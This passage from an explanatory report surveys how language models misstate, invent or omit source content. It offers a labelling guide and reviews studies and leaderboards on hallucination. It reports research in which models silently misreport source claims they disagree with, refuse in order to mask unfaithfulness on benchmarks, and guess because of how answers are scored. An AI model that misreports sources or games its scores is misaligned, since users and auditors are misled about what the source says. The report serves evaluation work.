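| Fabrication | Baseless information | Detail fabrication, causal fabrication, unsupported inference | Unverifiable |
| Contradiction | Conflict | No separate category | Contradicted |
| Distortion | Conflict | The other seven categories | Contradicted |
| Omission | None | None | None |

"Omission of qualifiers" belongs with distortion, despite its name, because the summary makes the claim but leaves out its qualifiers. None of the three schemes has a label for an exception that the answer never mentions.

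### Small changes that alter a duty

Each row below changes one element of a source sentence. Two rows use other invented sentences because the insurance rule contains no negation or hedge (a word such as "may" that marks uncertainty).

| Change | Source | Restatement | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal force | "It may ask for further documents once." | "It must ask for further documents once." | Staff request papers they do not need on every claim. |
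| Dropped negation | "Late proof of loss does not end the right to claim." | "Late proof of loss ends the right to claim." | A policyholder gives up a valid claim. |
| Widened scope | "Where it has notified the policyholder in writing that it suspects fraud…" | "Where it suspects fraud…" | An insurer that sent no notice takes 90 days instead of 30. |
| Lost exception | 7.1, read with 7.2 | "It must decide every claim within 30 days." | A policyholder with a fraud notice complains two months early. |
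| Moved deadline | "…of receiving proof of loss" | "…of receiving the last document it asked for" | An insurer that asks for a document on day 29 gains at least 29 days. |
| Swapped defined term | "proof of loss" | "proof of purchase" | A policyholder sends a till receipt and waits for a period that has not begun. |
| Removed hedge | "Two claims for the same item may indicate fraud." | "Two claims for the same item indicate fraud." | An honest policyholder gets a fraud notice and waits up to 90 days. |

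Some errors fit two categories. For example, writing "proof of purchase" replaces a term, which also changes the deadline. Reviewers will agree more easily if they record the words that changed and note the effect separately.

Reviewers should also record whom a change in wording favours. Changing "must" to "should" in a description of an insurer's duties helps the insurer, while changing "may" to "must" burdens it. A chatbot's errors are more serious if they mostly weaken the firm's duties to its customers than if the same number fall in both directions, but a count of errors alone would not show this.

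*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) defines "certainty distortion" as the likelihood that a model's rewording fails to preserve the degree of certainty in the source. In one example, the small model Qwen3 (8B) paraphrased a radiologist's tentative impression as a definite attribution to COPD, a chronic lung disease. When models rewrote scientific texts repeatedly, most of the distortion came in the first rewriting, but in medical texts the distortion grew with each pass. A firm that summarises its guidance, answers from the summary and then simplifies the answer risks distorting certainty at each step.

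Published writing shows a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. According to *SciZoom* (2026), hedging words in machine-learning abstracts fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after language models came into use, while assertive words such as "prove" and "show" held steady. There are no earlier, more cautious versions of these abstracts to compare them with, so changes in writing style could explain part of the fall.

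Hedged wording such as "approximately" also causes false alarms. In Guo and colleagues' system, it accounted for 52% of the sound claims that the detector wrongly flagged.

### Findings that grow in the retelling

The most detailed evidence of widened scope comes from summaries of scientific papers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals, which were 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They classed a conclusion as generalised if it did at least one of three things:

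- It applied a result to a whole category without a quantifier such as "many" or "75%". Linguists call such a statement a generic.
- It reported the result in the present tense instead of the past.
- It recommended an action.

Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts already had a generalised conclusion. When the researchers simply asked for a summary of each, the number with generalised conclusions rose to 31 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 46 with DeepSeek, 65 with ChatGPT-4o and 89 with Llama 3.3. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies raised the number further for DeepSeek (87), ChatGPT-4o (80) and Llama (93), and lowered it only for Claude (24). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that naming the error may make it more likely, just as telling people not to think of something can make them think of it, but they did not test this. A firm that adds "be accurate" to its instructions should therefore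 measure whether it helps.

For the full articles, the researchers also compared the models' summaries with those that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. University press officers might have done worse than these experts.

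Some of the changes are serious. One abstract reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, omitting the dose, the comparison and the duration. Other changes are slight, as when a DeepSeek summary of a finding on weight-loss surgery still specified adults with obesity but changed "was associated" to "is associated". Because the study counts both kinds of change, its rates probably overstate how often a summary would mislead someone.

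The change of tense matters little for rulebooks, which already use the present tense. But omitting a dose, a group or a period from a finding is much like omitting a condition from a rule. The models all date from early 2025 or before, so the figures do not describe current models.

A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), examined how people and newer models interpret such sentences. In it, 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated 18 findings from psychology and medicine. One five-point scale ran from applying "only to the people studied" to applying to "all people". On that scale, psychologists rated generic statements 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek rated them 0.53 points higher.

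The people and the models also chose the best wording for a typical result. Of the people, 64% chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, while DeepSeek's choices mostly matched those of the people. The experiment measured ratings and preferences, so it doesn't show whether these models overgeneralise when they write summaries. Experts read a broad sentence more narrowly than customers do, so an expert auditing answers may pass one that a customer would apply too widely.

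### When leaving something out is an error

Every short answer leaves something out, so a reviewer who marked every gap as an error would fail them all. Many checkers, however, don't penalize omissions at all. One prompt that Pawar and colleagues used to grade answers accepts an incomplete answer as long as its core is not wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) prints the instructions of a model judge in production use for clinical notes. Under those instructions, information in the transcript but missing from the note is not an error, so a note that left out a patient's drug allergy would pass. An auditor should read a checker's instructions before relying on its faithfulness score.

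A model asked to look for omissions may still miss them. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could identify text that had been removed from a document. The models did poorly, and did worse when less text was missing. Marking the removals with placeholders improved the results substantially.

People can miss omissions too. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a study of answers about research papers, notes that a subtle omission can do as much harm as a major one because the answer seems sufficient. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) found that mental-health answers were more likely to omit information when the user's message was long or expressed great distress, as is common in real requests for help. An audit that uses only short, tidy questions would probably underestimate how often answers omit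 information.

Auditors can decide which omissions count by the harm they could cause. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) uses a prompt that instructs a model to find the smallest omission from a medical answer that could cause a patient even very slight harm, and to grade that harm. Few short answers would pass such a low threshold. The model is also told to compare the answer with medical literature in general, whereas a faithfulness audit compares it with a particular source.

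For regulated text, a better test starts from the question. Leaving out a passage is an error if both of these conditions hold:

1. Nothing in the question rules out that the passage applies to the person asking.
2. If it does apply, reading it would change what a reasonable person does, or expects to owe or be owed.

If a policyholder asks, "How long does my insurer have to decide?", the answer must include 7.2, because the policyholder may have received a fraud notice, but it can omit 7.3. If the policyholder adds that the insurer has ruled out fraud, the answer can omit 7.2 as well. If the policyholder instead asks whether the insurer can demand documents a second time, the answer must include 7.3 and can omit the rest.

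An obvious objection is that the result depends on who is asking. A claims lawyer already knows about 7.2, so "30 days" may be all the lawyer needs. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, make this point about summaries in general. They express the value of a summary of length $L$ as

$$V(L) = \frac{R(L)\cdot U(L)}{C(L)}$$

where $R$ is how much of the source the reader can reconstruct, $U$ is whether the reader can act on the text, and $C$ is the attention it takes to read. Shortening a summary at first raises its value, because $C$ falls. Below some length, the summary no longer contains the conditions that make its claims valid, and $U$ collapses. That length depends on the reader and the question, so no single length is safe for everyone. The formula illustrates an argument and does not come from measurements, but the missing fraud exception is a good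 example of it.

The test depends on who is asking, but an auditor can make this explicit by describing the asker in advance, for example as "a policyholder with no legal training, about whom we know only what the question states". Both reviewers then apply the test to the same person. If the firm later offers the chatbot to its claims staff, it needs a new description and new labels. Spitale and Germani expect most harm to come from this kind of reuse, where a summary adequate for one purpose is used for another. They present this as a prediction, since nobody has yet tracked such a summary from first use to last.

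They also argue that links to sources make shorter summaries safe, because readers can look up what is missing. When a summary states a rule, this works only if readers know they need to look. Someone with a fraud notice who reads "30 days" has no reason to click the link. They would have a reason if the answer said "30 days, or longer if your insurer has told you in writing that it suspects fraud" and linked to 7.2. A firm could reasonably accept this longer version or require the answer to state the 90 days, but it has to choose before labelling begins.

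A large rulebook may also contain dozens of remote exceptions that pass the test. Before anyone sees the answers, a legal expert should therefore list the passages that each answer must include and record the reasons for excluding any others. The list makes omissions easier to find because reviewers can look for specific items.

### A labelling guide

Before labelling starts, the audit lead fixes the source text and its date, the description of the person asking, and the required passages for each question. Two reviewers then work separately through these steps:

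1. Split the answer into claims, and complete each one so that it makes sense by itself.
2. Find the source passages on the same subject. If they support the claim as the person asking would understand it, mark it as supported and go to the next claim.
3. If the claim restates a passage but changes its meaning, mark a distortion. Name the changed element (party, modal verb, negation, condition, exception, number, starting event, defined term or certainty) and whom the change favours.
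4. If the claim is unsupported and does not restate a passage, ask whether it and the source could both be true. If so, mark a fabrication. If not, mark a contradiction.
5. After the last claim, go through the required passages. Mark an omission for each one that the answer leaves out, unless another label already records the loss.
6. Mark each error as material if it could change what a reasonable user does, owes or is owed. Omissions of required passages are material already, because they have passed that test.

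To check certainty in step 3, reviewers can borrow yes-or-no questions from *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026), including whether the summary overstates a conclusion by dropping a hedge such as "may" or "suggests", and whether it presents a hypothesis as an established fact.

Suppose a policyholder asks how long the insurer has to decide a claim, and the chatbot replies: "It must decide every claim within 30 days of receiving proof of loss. After that, it must pay you interest. A fraud notice makes no difference." The first sentence is a distortion, because "every" removes the exception in 7.2. The second is a fabrication, and the third is a contradiction. Reviewers do not also record an omission for 7.2, because they have already counted its loss as a distortion.

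Even with a guide, reviewers will probably agree more often on whether an answer is wrong than on which words are wrong. In Niu and colleagues' project, pairs of annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole responses but 78.8% of marked passages. Where they differed considerably, a third review followed. A firm can have its two reviewers label a trial batch, discuss their differences and clarify the guide, then start the audit on fresh answers.

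## What GPT-3.5-era models got wrong, and what later models changed

In two studies, people counted the errors made by the June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. One study gave the models short texts from the web, and the other gave them hospital notes. Both models are long obsolete, so their error rates don't describe current models. But comparing GPT-3.5-turbo with the stronger GPT-4 shows which errors became rarer as models improved and which did not.

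### Equal totals, different errors

Niu and colleagues built the RAGTruth collection by giving six models the same 2,965 tasks. In 989 of them, the model answered an everyday question from three retrieved passages, which averaged about 240 words in total. In another 1,033, it described a restaurant or bar from a list of attributes and a few customer reviews, and in 943 it summarised a news article. The annotators marked details as unsupported if the supplied text did not contain them, even if they were true. The table counts responses with at least one unsupported span.

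| Task | Responses per model | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 989 | 75 | 48 (probably 42) |
| Describing businesses | 1,033 | 272 | 290 |
| Summarising news | 943 | 54 | 74 |
| All tasks | 2,965 | 401 | 406 |

Niu and colleagues print 48 for GPT-4's answers to questions, but their row and column totals add up only if the number is 42. The lower number also matches a later result. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) reanalysed 961 of GPT-4's answers and found unsupported material in 4.4% of them, or about 42, compared with 8.1% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

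Both models failed about 14% of the time over all tasks. Business descriptions account for roughly 70% of each model's faulty responses, so this total mostly measures how the models handled lists of attributes, including the blanks that some models read as "no". GPT-4 did better on questions, the task closest to a rulebook chatbot, with 36% fewer faulty answers by the printed count and 44% fewer by the corrected one. It had more faulty news summaries, but that difference could be chance.

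The other four models did much worse on the same questions. Meta's Llama-2-7B included unsupported material in 510 of its 989 answers, so error rates varied widely among 2023 models even on one task.

Most errors in answers to questions were additions to the passages rather than conflicts with them, but the conflicts could be slight. According to one passage, 3D ultrasound scans are best done between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, and the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. A model's answer gave 20 to 32 weeks for the best pictures. Both numbers are in the passage, so a reviewer who only checked that they appeared there would have passed the answer.

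Shen's results suggest that the stronger model's errors were also harder to detect. He scored each answer by how closely its sentences resembled the retrieved passages. Unsupported answers scored lower than sound ones for the Llama-2 models but higher for GPT-4. When asked how to clean under a laptop keyboard without removing the keys, GPT-4 added unsupported material in wording so close to the passages that the answer got the top score. The finding is plausible but tentative, because Shen's test set had only 146 GPT-4 answers, and at a rate of 4.4% about six of them would be faulty.

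### A hundred emergency notes

The hospital study is more informative about omissions, which RAGTruth did not count. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) randomly selected 100 visits to a San Francisco emergency department that ended with the patient going home or to another facility instead of being admitted. They instructed each model to turn the doctor's note, typically about 800 words, into a discharge summary without adding anything that was not in the note.

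Two emergency doctors in training checked each summary independently. They counted three things:

- An inaccuracy is a statement that the note contradicts, which covers both contradictions and distortions.
- A hallucination is a fabrication, where the correct information does not appear in the note at all.
- An omission is relevant clinical information that the summary left out, in the reviewer's judgement.

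| Summaries with | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 10% | 33% |
| At least one inaccuracy | 36% | 10% |
| At least one hallucination | 64% | 42% |
| At least one omission | 50% | 47% |

Inaccuracies fell by almost three quarters, hallucinations by a third, and omissions hardly at all. Some of this comes from length. GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries had a median of 370 words and GPT-4's had 235, so GPT-4 had fewer chances to go wrong. A rough correction is to assume that errors occur at random at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per 100 words. The share of summaries with at least one error is then

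$$1 - e^{-\lambda L}$$

where $L$ is the length in hundreds of words. Solving for $\lambda$ gives 0.28 hallucinations per 100 words for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.23 for GPT-4, a fall of only about 16%. For inaccuracies the rate falls from 0.12 to 0.045, which is still a drop of more than 60%. So GPT-4 was much better at restating what the note contained, but per word it invented almost as much.

Of the 48 hallucinations that Williams and colleagues categorised, 27 concerned what should happen after the visit, such as specialist appointments nobody had arranged or warnings about when to return. Discharge summaries normally include appointments and return warnings, so a model can produce them as likely text even when the note doesn't mention them.

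Another 15 filled gaps left when the hospital removed identifying details from the notes, which sometimes removed clinical words too. GPT-4 wrote something plausible instead, in one case "headache", without indicating that text was missing. A hospital using its own complete notes would not see this error, so the 42% probably overstates the rate it would get. But the same thing could happen with an insurer's claim file that contains a blank field or an illegible scan.

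A senior emergency doctor then scored the potential harm of each GPT-4 error from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The average was 0.57. Inaccuracies, which had become rare, were the most harmful type on average at 0.70, followed by omissions at 0.67 and hallucinations at 0.42. Some errors scored far above these averages. The worst was a hallucination that scored 6, in which GPT-4 filled in a redacted diagnosis as vertigo probably caused by a stroke, when the patient had a migraine. Two omissions scored 4. One summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's emergency stroke response, and another left out a measurement of eye pressure. The scores rest on one doctor's judgement, and the doctor did not score GPT-3.5-turbo's errors, so the study doesn't show whether errors became less harmful as well as less frequent.

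### Legal questions, from memory and with a search

Closed-book models had higher error rates on law. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Dahl and colleagues that found general-purpose models hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal questions on average. Legal research publishers offered retrieval as the remedy, and one Thomson Reuters executive said it reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

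Magesh and colleagues tested that promise in the spring of 2024 by putting 202 questions to three commercial tools and to a version of GPT-4 with no documents. The questions included bar exam problems, points on which courts in different places disagree, overruled cases, and questions that rest on a false assumption. They registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they could not afterwards select the ones that made the products look bad.

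Magesh and colleagues counted a response as hallucinated if it was incorrect, or if it was correct but "misgrounded", meaning that it cited a source for a key statement but misinterpreted that source or cited one that did not apply. Their example is a true statement about the constitutional right to same-sex marriage that cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They judged answers against the governing law, not the text the search returned, so an answer that perfectly reports a retrieved case from the wrong jurisdiction is still misgrounded. The resulting rates therefore combine retrieval and generation failures. The rates leave out most omissions, because a partly complete answer counted as correct if everything in it was true.

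LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and answered 65% accurately. Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on 33% and answered 42% accurately. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated on 17% too, but only because 62% of its responses were refusals or lacked citations. Nearly half of its remaining responses contained hallucinations, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, which gave them more room for error. They averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI.

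All three tools hallucinated less than closed-book GPT-4. The comparison was a little unfair to GPT-4 because its instructions were not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which discourages "I don't know" answers. The tools used their makers' own instructions.

Retrieval also changed what the errors looked like. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law that made it a crime to camp on state land, and cited the case in which the Missouri Supreme Court had struck that law down. Westlaw's tool attributed a promise about users' intellectual property to a court, when the court had only been describing a promise made by one of the parties. It also reported several rulings as the opposite of what the court had decided. Each of these answers cited a real and relevant case, and a reader had to open the case to find the mistake. Outright invention was less typical but still occurred. Westlaw's tool also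 quoted a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist.

These rates describe products as they were in April and May 2024. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test.

### Scores for later models

Public leaderboards now rank models by how closely their responses follow supplied documents. Three of them published scores in 2025 that include successors to GPT-4, but their methods differ substantially.

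Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark uses documents of up to 32,000 tokens from finance, law, medicine, retail and technology. For each document, people wrote a request that needs a long response. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) explains that two model judges examine each response, and that a single unsupported claim is enough to fail it. A response also fails if it is too vague to be useful, for example, if a user asks why revenue fell and it says only that the company "faced challenges". The score is the average of the two judges' pass rates.

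Vectara, which sells retrieval software and hallucination-detection tools, asks each model to summarise more than 7,700 articles. Its own detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Refusals do not count against a model, but Vectara reports how often each model answered. FaithJudge, a related leaderboard, uses a model judge whose prompt includes human-annotated examples. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B.

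The table converts the FACTS scores to failure rates, so lower is better in every column. A dash means the published results cited here include no figure for that model.

| Model | FACTS Grounding, failed | Vectara, hallucinated | FaithJudge, hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | – | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.1% | – | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 30.4% | over 10% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.0% | 13.6% | – |
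| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.2% | over 10% | – |
| Grok 4 | 45.3% | over 10% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.4% | – | 11.9% |

GPT-4.1 failed more than half the time on the FACTS leaderboard and about an eighth of the time on FaithJudge. The figures could both be right, because the leaderboards score differently. FACTS requires long responses, penalises vagueness and fails the whole response for one bad claim, while FaithJudge counts only hallucinations. The automatic judges also make errors, and the two FACTS judges agreed with human raters on just 76% and 72% of a test set.

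Newer models were sometimes less faithful to source documents than the models they replaced. On FACTS Grounding, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 74.2%, a gap wider than the margins of error. Yet Gemini 3 Pro was far better at answering from memory and using web search. GPT-5 scored 69.6% and GPT-5.1 only 50.0%. Anthropic's models improved, from 54.8% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 62.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. A firm that upgraded because the new model was more capable in general could have ended up with a less faithful chatbot.

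A model can also improve its score by declining to answer, much as Ask Practical Law AI kept its hallucination rate down. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) calls this "faithfulness masking". When researchers told GPT-5 mini not to make things up, it became almost perfectly faithful on long documents, but at the same settings where it had stopped finding the requested facts. To guard against this, Vectara limits its top-25 list to models that answered at least 95% of the time. An auditor who receives a hallucination rate from a supplier should also ask for the answer rate.

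None of these scores is for a model released in 2026. The closest recent evidence on regulated text is the data protection test by Das and colleagues, where the best system also used a 2025 model, GPT-5.

### Why models misreport

Researchers have proposed several causes, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

One explanation is that training rewards guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025. The arithmetic is simple. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", a model that is right with probability $p$ expects $p$ points from guessing and none from abstaining. Guessing therefore pays however small $p$ is. If a wrong answer costs $k$ points, guessing pays only when

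$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

A closed-book test by Cheng and colleagues illustrates the incentive to guess. OpenAI's o3 got 57.0% of the questions right and declined 1.9%, leaving about 41% that it attempted but did not get right. GPT-5 got 55.7% right and declined 13.3%, leaving about 31%. o3 therefore ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave roughly ten more bad answers per hundred questions. This is good evidence that common scoring methods favour guessing, but weaker evidence about answers drawn from documents. GPT-4's tendency to fill in redacted text resembles guessing, but Williams and colleagues did not compare models trained with different rewards, so their results do not show whether the same incentive caused it.

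Compression is a second explanation. A model's parameters hold far less than its training text, so it retains common patterns better than details and may retain little about an obscure case. This fits the high closed-book error rates on law. Supplying the text should largely solve the problem, but Magesh and colleagues suggest a way it could persist, which they did not test. A model has usually seen much more text about a general rule than about its exceptions, and it may follow that training even when the retrieved passage states the exception. In the invented insurance rule, the model would answer "30 days" even with 7.2 in the input. Tests that alter the source have found that models sometimes answer from memory instead of the text, though recent models rarely do so on simple facts when their instructions are clear.

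The effect of long inputs depends on the task. Niu and colleagues sorted the texts for each task into three groups by length. For news summaries, the average number of unsupported spans per response rose from 0.29 with the shortest articles to 0.44 with the longest. For questions, it stayed at about 0.5, but even the longest set of passages had only 400 words. Vectara also found higher rates for longer articles and for more complex ones. If long documents also tend to be complex, complexity may explain part of the apparent effect of length. Separating the two would require asking the same question about the same passage in inputs of different lengths.

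The best experimental evidence concerns a less obvious cause, the training that makes models safe and agreeable. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for one central claim. One version made a claim that models accept and the other made a claim that they reject, such as a piece of health misinformation. The models only had to summarise the document, so a faithful summary would report the claim either way. The researchers measured the gap

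$$\Delta = P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{model agrees}) - P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{model disagrees})$$

and counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer.

Every model had a positive gap. With a plain request for a summary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at 32 percentage points, and was faithful to 67% of the documents it disagreed with. Because some developers publish their models at successive stages of training, Zahraei and colleagues could also see when the gap arose. For the open model Tulu 3 with 70 billion parameters, the gap was 4 points after training on example answers and 31 points after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

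The way this model failed also changed. On safety-related documents, the share of its summaries that stated the opposite of the source with no sign of an error rose from 6% to 47%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in only 1% of cases and usually refused instead, which a user would at least notice.

Zahraei and colleagues think that preference data teaches models to avoid repeating harmful claims, and that models then also avoid other claims they believe are false. Learning to avoid harmful claims cannot fully explain the gap, because preference training still added 11.5 points to it in a run without the safety data. It is also unclear how much this matters for a rulebook, because an insurance deadline is not misinformation and the gap almost vanished on subjects where models had no firm belief. The risk is more serious for a clinical record of what a patient said, or for a complaint file containing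 allegations that a model has learned not to repeat.

The evidence is mixed on whether written reasoning before an answer helps. In the same experiment, it made one large Llama model worse, widening the gap from 26 to 41 points. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that small reasoning models often depart from the supplied text, more so in their reasoning than in their final answers. Vectara also reports hallucination rates above 10% for several well-known reasoning models. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before answering, has the best score on FACTS Grounding, while o3, another reasoning model, is near the bottom with 36.2%, so reasoning alone does not explain the difference.

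### Which errors fell, and which rates still apply

Later models reduced misstatements of source content the most. For example, 10% of GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries of emergency notes contained errors about the patient's past medical history, compared with 1% of GPT-4's. Fabrication fell less, and much of that decrease disappears after accounting for shorter summaries. On legal questions, retrieval lowered the overall error rate, and a larger share of the remaining errors involved real sources that the tool misread or that did not apply.

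Omissions fell least, and it is hard to say whether they have fallen since. Vectara and FaithJudge do not count them. FACTS fails a response that hardly addresses the request, but a detailed answer that leaves out a single exception would pass. For example, an answer of "30 days" that omits the exception for suspected fraud would get full marks on all three. Higher scores on these leaderboards are therefore weak evidence that omissions have fallen.

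An old model's hallucination rate does not carry over to a new model, both because models improve and because the rate depends on the documents, questions, instructions and definition of an error used in the test. When Vectara replaced its original 1,000 articles with longer and harder ones, the leading models' hallucination rates came out much higher, though nothing suggested that the models had got worse. Even the direction of a change can depend on the task. GPT-4 had fewer faulty responses than GPT-3.5-turbo on questions but more on business descriptions.

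The 64% from GPT-3.5-turbo's emergency summaries is not a good reason for a firm to reject a current model, and a 3.3% score on Vectara's leaderboard does not prove that a supplier's insurance chatbot is safe, because neither figure comes from the firm's rulebook or its customers' questions. The older studies are more useful for deciding what to test. An auditor can leave a field blank to see whether the model fills it, ask a question whose answer depends on an exception, and include a case that a later court overruled.

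## Testing each statement for support

Most methods of checking an answer against its source follow the same four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Find the part of the source that bears on each claim.
3. Decide whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or does not address it.
4. Combine the verdicts into a result for the whole answer.

The invented insurance rule gives an insurer 30 days from proof of loss to decide a claim (7.1), or 90 days after a written notice of suspected fraud (7.2). The insurer may ask for further documents once (7.3). A policyholder asks how long the insurer has, and the chatbot replies: "The insurer must decide within 30 days of receiving proof of loss, or 20 days if it has sent you a fraud notice. If it is late, it must pay you interest."

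| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer must decide within 30 days of receiving proof of loss. | 7.1 | Supported |
| The insurer must decide within 20 days if it has sent a fraud notice. | 7.2 | Contradicted |
| A late insurer must pay interest. | None | Not addressed |

In the fourth step, the checker can report the share of supported claims, here one in three, or fail the whole answer if any claim is unsupported. The stricter rule suits regulated work better, because a share lets several correct background statements offset one wrong deadline. But the stricter rule also makes the checker's mistakes matter more. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of supported claims and its mistakes are independent, it would fail about 60% of fully supported answers with 18 claims, the average number per answer in Das and colleagues' test.

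A firm can run these steps in an audit or on live answers. Many applications use the verdict to decide when to use a fallback, as Filice, Haramaty and colleagues (2025) note in *Generate but Verify*. The fallback might be a second search or a refusal.

Finding omissions takes a second comparison, from the source to the answer.

### Why counting shared words fails

An older approach counts the words that an answer shares with a reference text instead of checking each claim. The best-known score of this kind is ROUGE. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three versions: ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

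Rule 7.1, "An insurer must decide a claim within 30 days of receiving proof of loss", has 14 words. Changing "must" to "may" removes the insurer's duty but leaves the other 13 words in place, so the altered sentence scores 13/14, or 0.93, on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, and 11/13, or 0.85, on ROUGE-2. The faithful paraphrase "Once proof of loss arrives, the insurer has 30 days to reach its decision" also has 14 words but shares only six with the rule, so it scores 0.43 on ROUGE-1. Any pass mark high enough to reject the altered sentence would therefore also reject the faithful paraphrase.

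Logicians treat the two verbs as different operators. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) writes "one must do A" as OA and "one may do A" as PA. Here, A is the 13 shared words. The remaining word determines whether the insurer has a duty, but ROUGE gives it the same weight as "of".

BERTScore compares embeddings instead of exact words, so it handles paraphrase better. Gokhan and colleagues point out that it still cannot check for contradictions or missing obligations.

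ROUGE can also mislead researchers who use it to test other checkers. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), hallucination detectors scored far lower when a measure closer to human judgement was used instead of ROUGE to identify wrong answers.

### How finely to split an answer

The usual unit for splitting comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They define an atomic fact as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. They had models write biographies of 183 people, and annotators checked each fact against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones, so a verdict on a whole sentence would often have been half wrong. The score for a response $y$ with the set of facts $A_y$ is

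$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} [a \text{ is supported by the source}]$$

where the bracket again equals 1 if true and 0 if not. A model's FActScore is the average over the responses in which it did not refuse. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the pieces of the source neither conflict nor overlap. Biographies come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions, but a rulebook doesn't, because a deadline matters more than a background remark and 7.2 overrides 7.1 for some policyholders.

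Min and colleagues also examined 30 of the PerplexityAI facts that annotators had marked as unsupported. In 13 cases, a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted the fact. In another seven, the annotators had to read the whole page to confirm that it never mentioned, say, a film role. Three were annotator errors, typically made because the person's page didn't mention the fact, and in one of these a different Wikipedia page supported it. "Not addressed" is therefore the verdict that takes the most work to reach, and in a rulebook the missing support may be in another chapter.

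Splitting too little and splitting too much both cause errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that compound statements left whole tended to pass when the evidence supported only part of them. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) warns that aggressive splitting can remove a claim's context. For example, careless splitting of "If the insurer has sent you a fraud notice, it must decide within 90 days" produces "The insurer has sent you a fraud notice", which the answer never asserted, and "The insurer must decide within 90 days", which is false as a general statement. For regulated text, each claim should keep a duty together with its condition, the party it binds and the event that starts the time limit.

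Whether splitting makes the verdicts more accurate is less clear. In tests reported in *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting changed GPT-4's accuracy by 0.3 points, lowered that of the best small checker by 1.4, and multiplied the cost by two to four. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped when each part had its own matching evidence and a reliable verdict, but otherwise could have no effect or even do harm. Splitting is also useful in an audit because it shows which claim failed, whereas a reviewer given a single verdict on a paragraph could not tell from it that the problem was one "should".

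### Classifiers that compare two texts

A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral toward it. These three probabilities add up to 1. When the source is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis, the three outcomes roughly mean that the source supports the claim, contradicts it, or does not address it.

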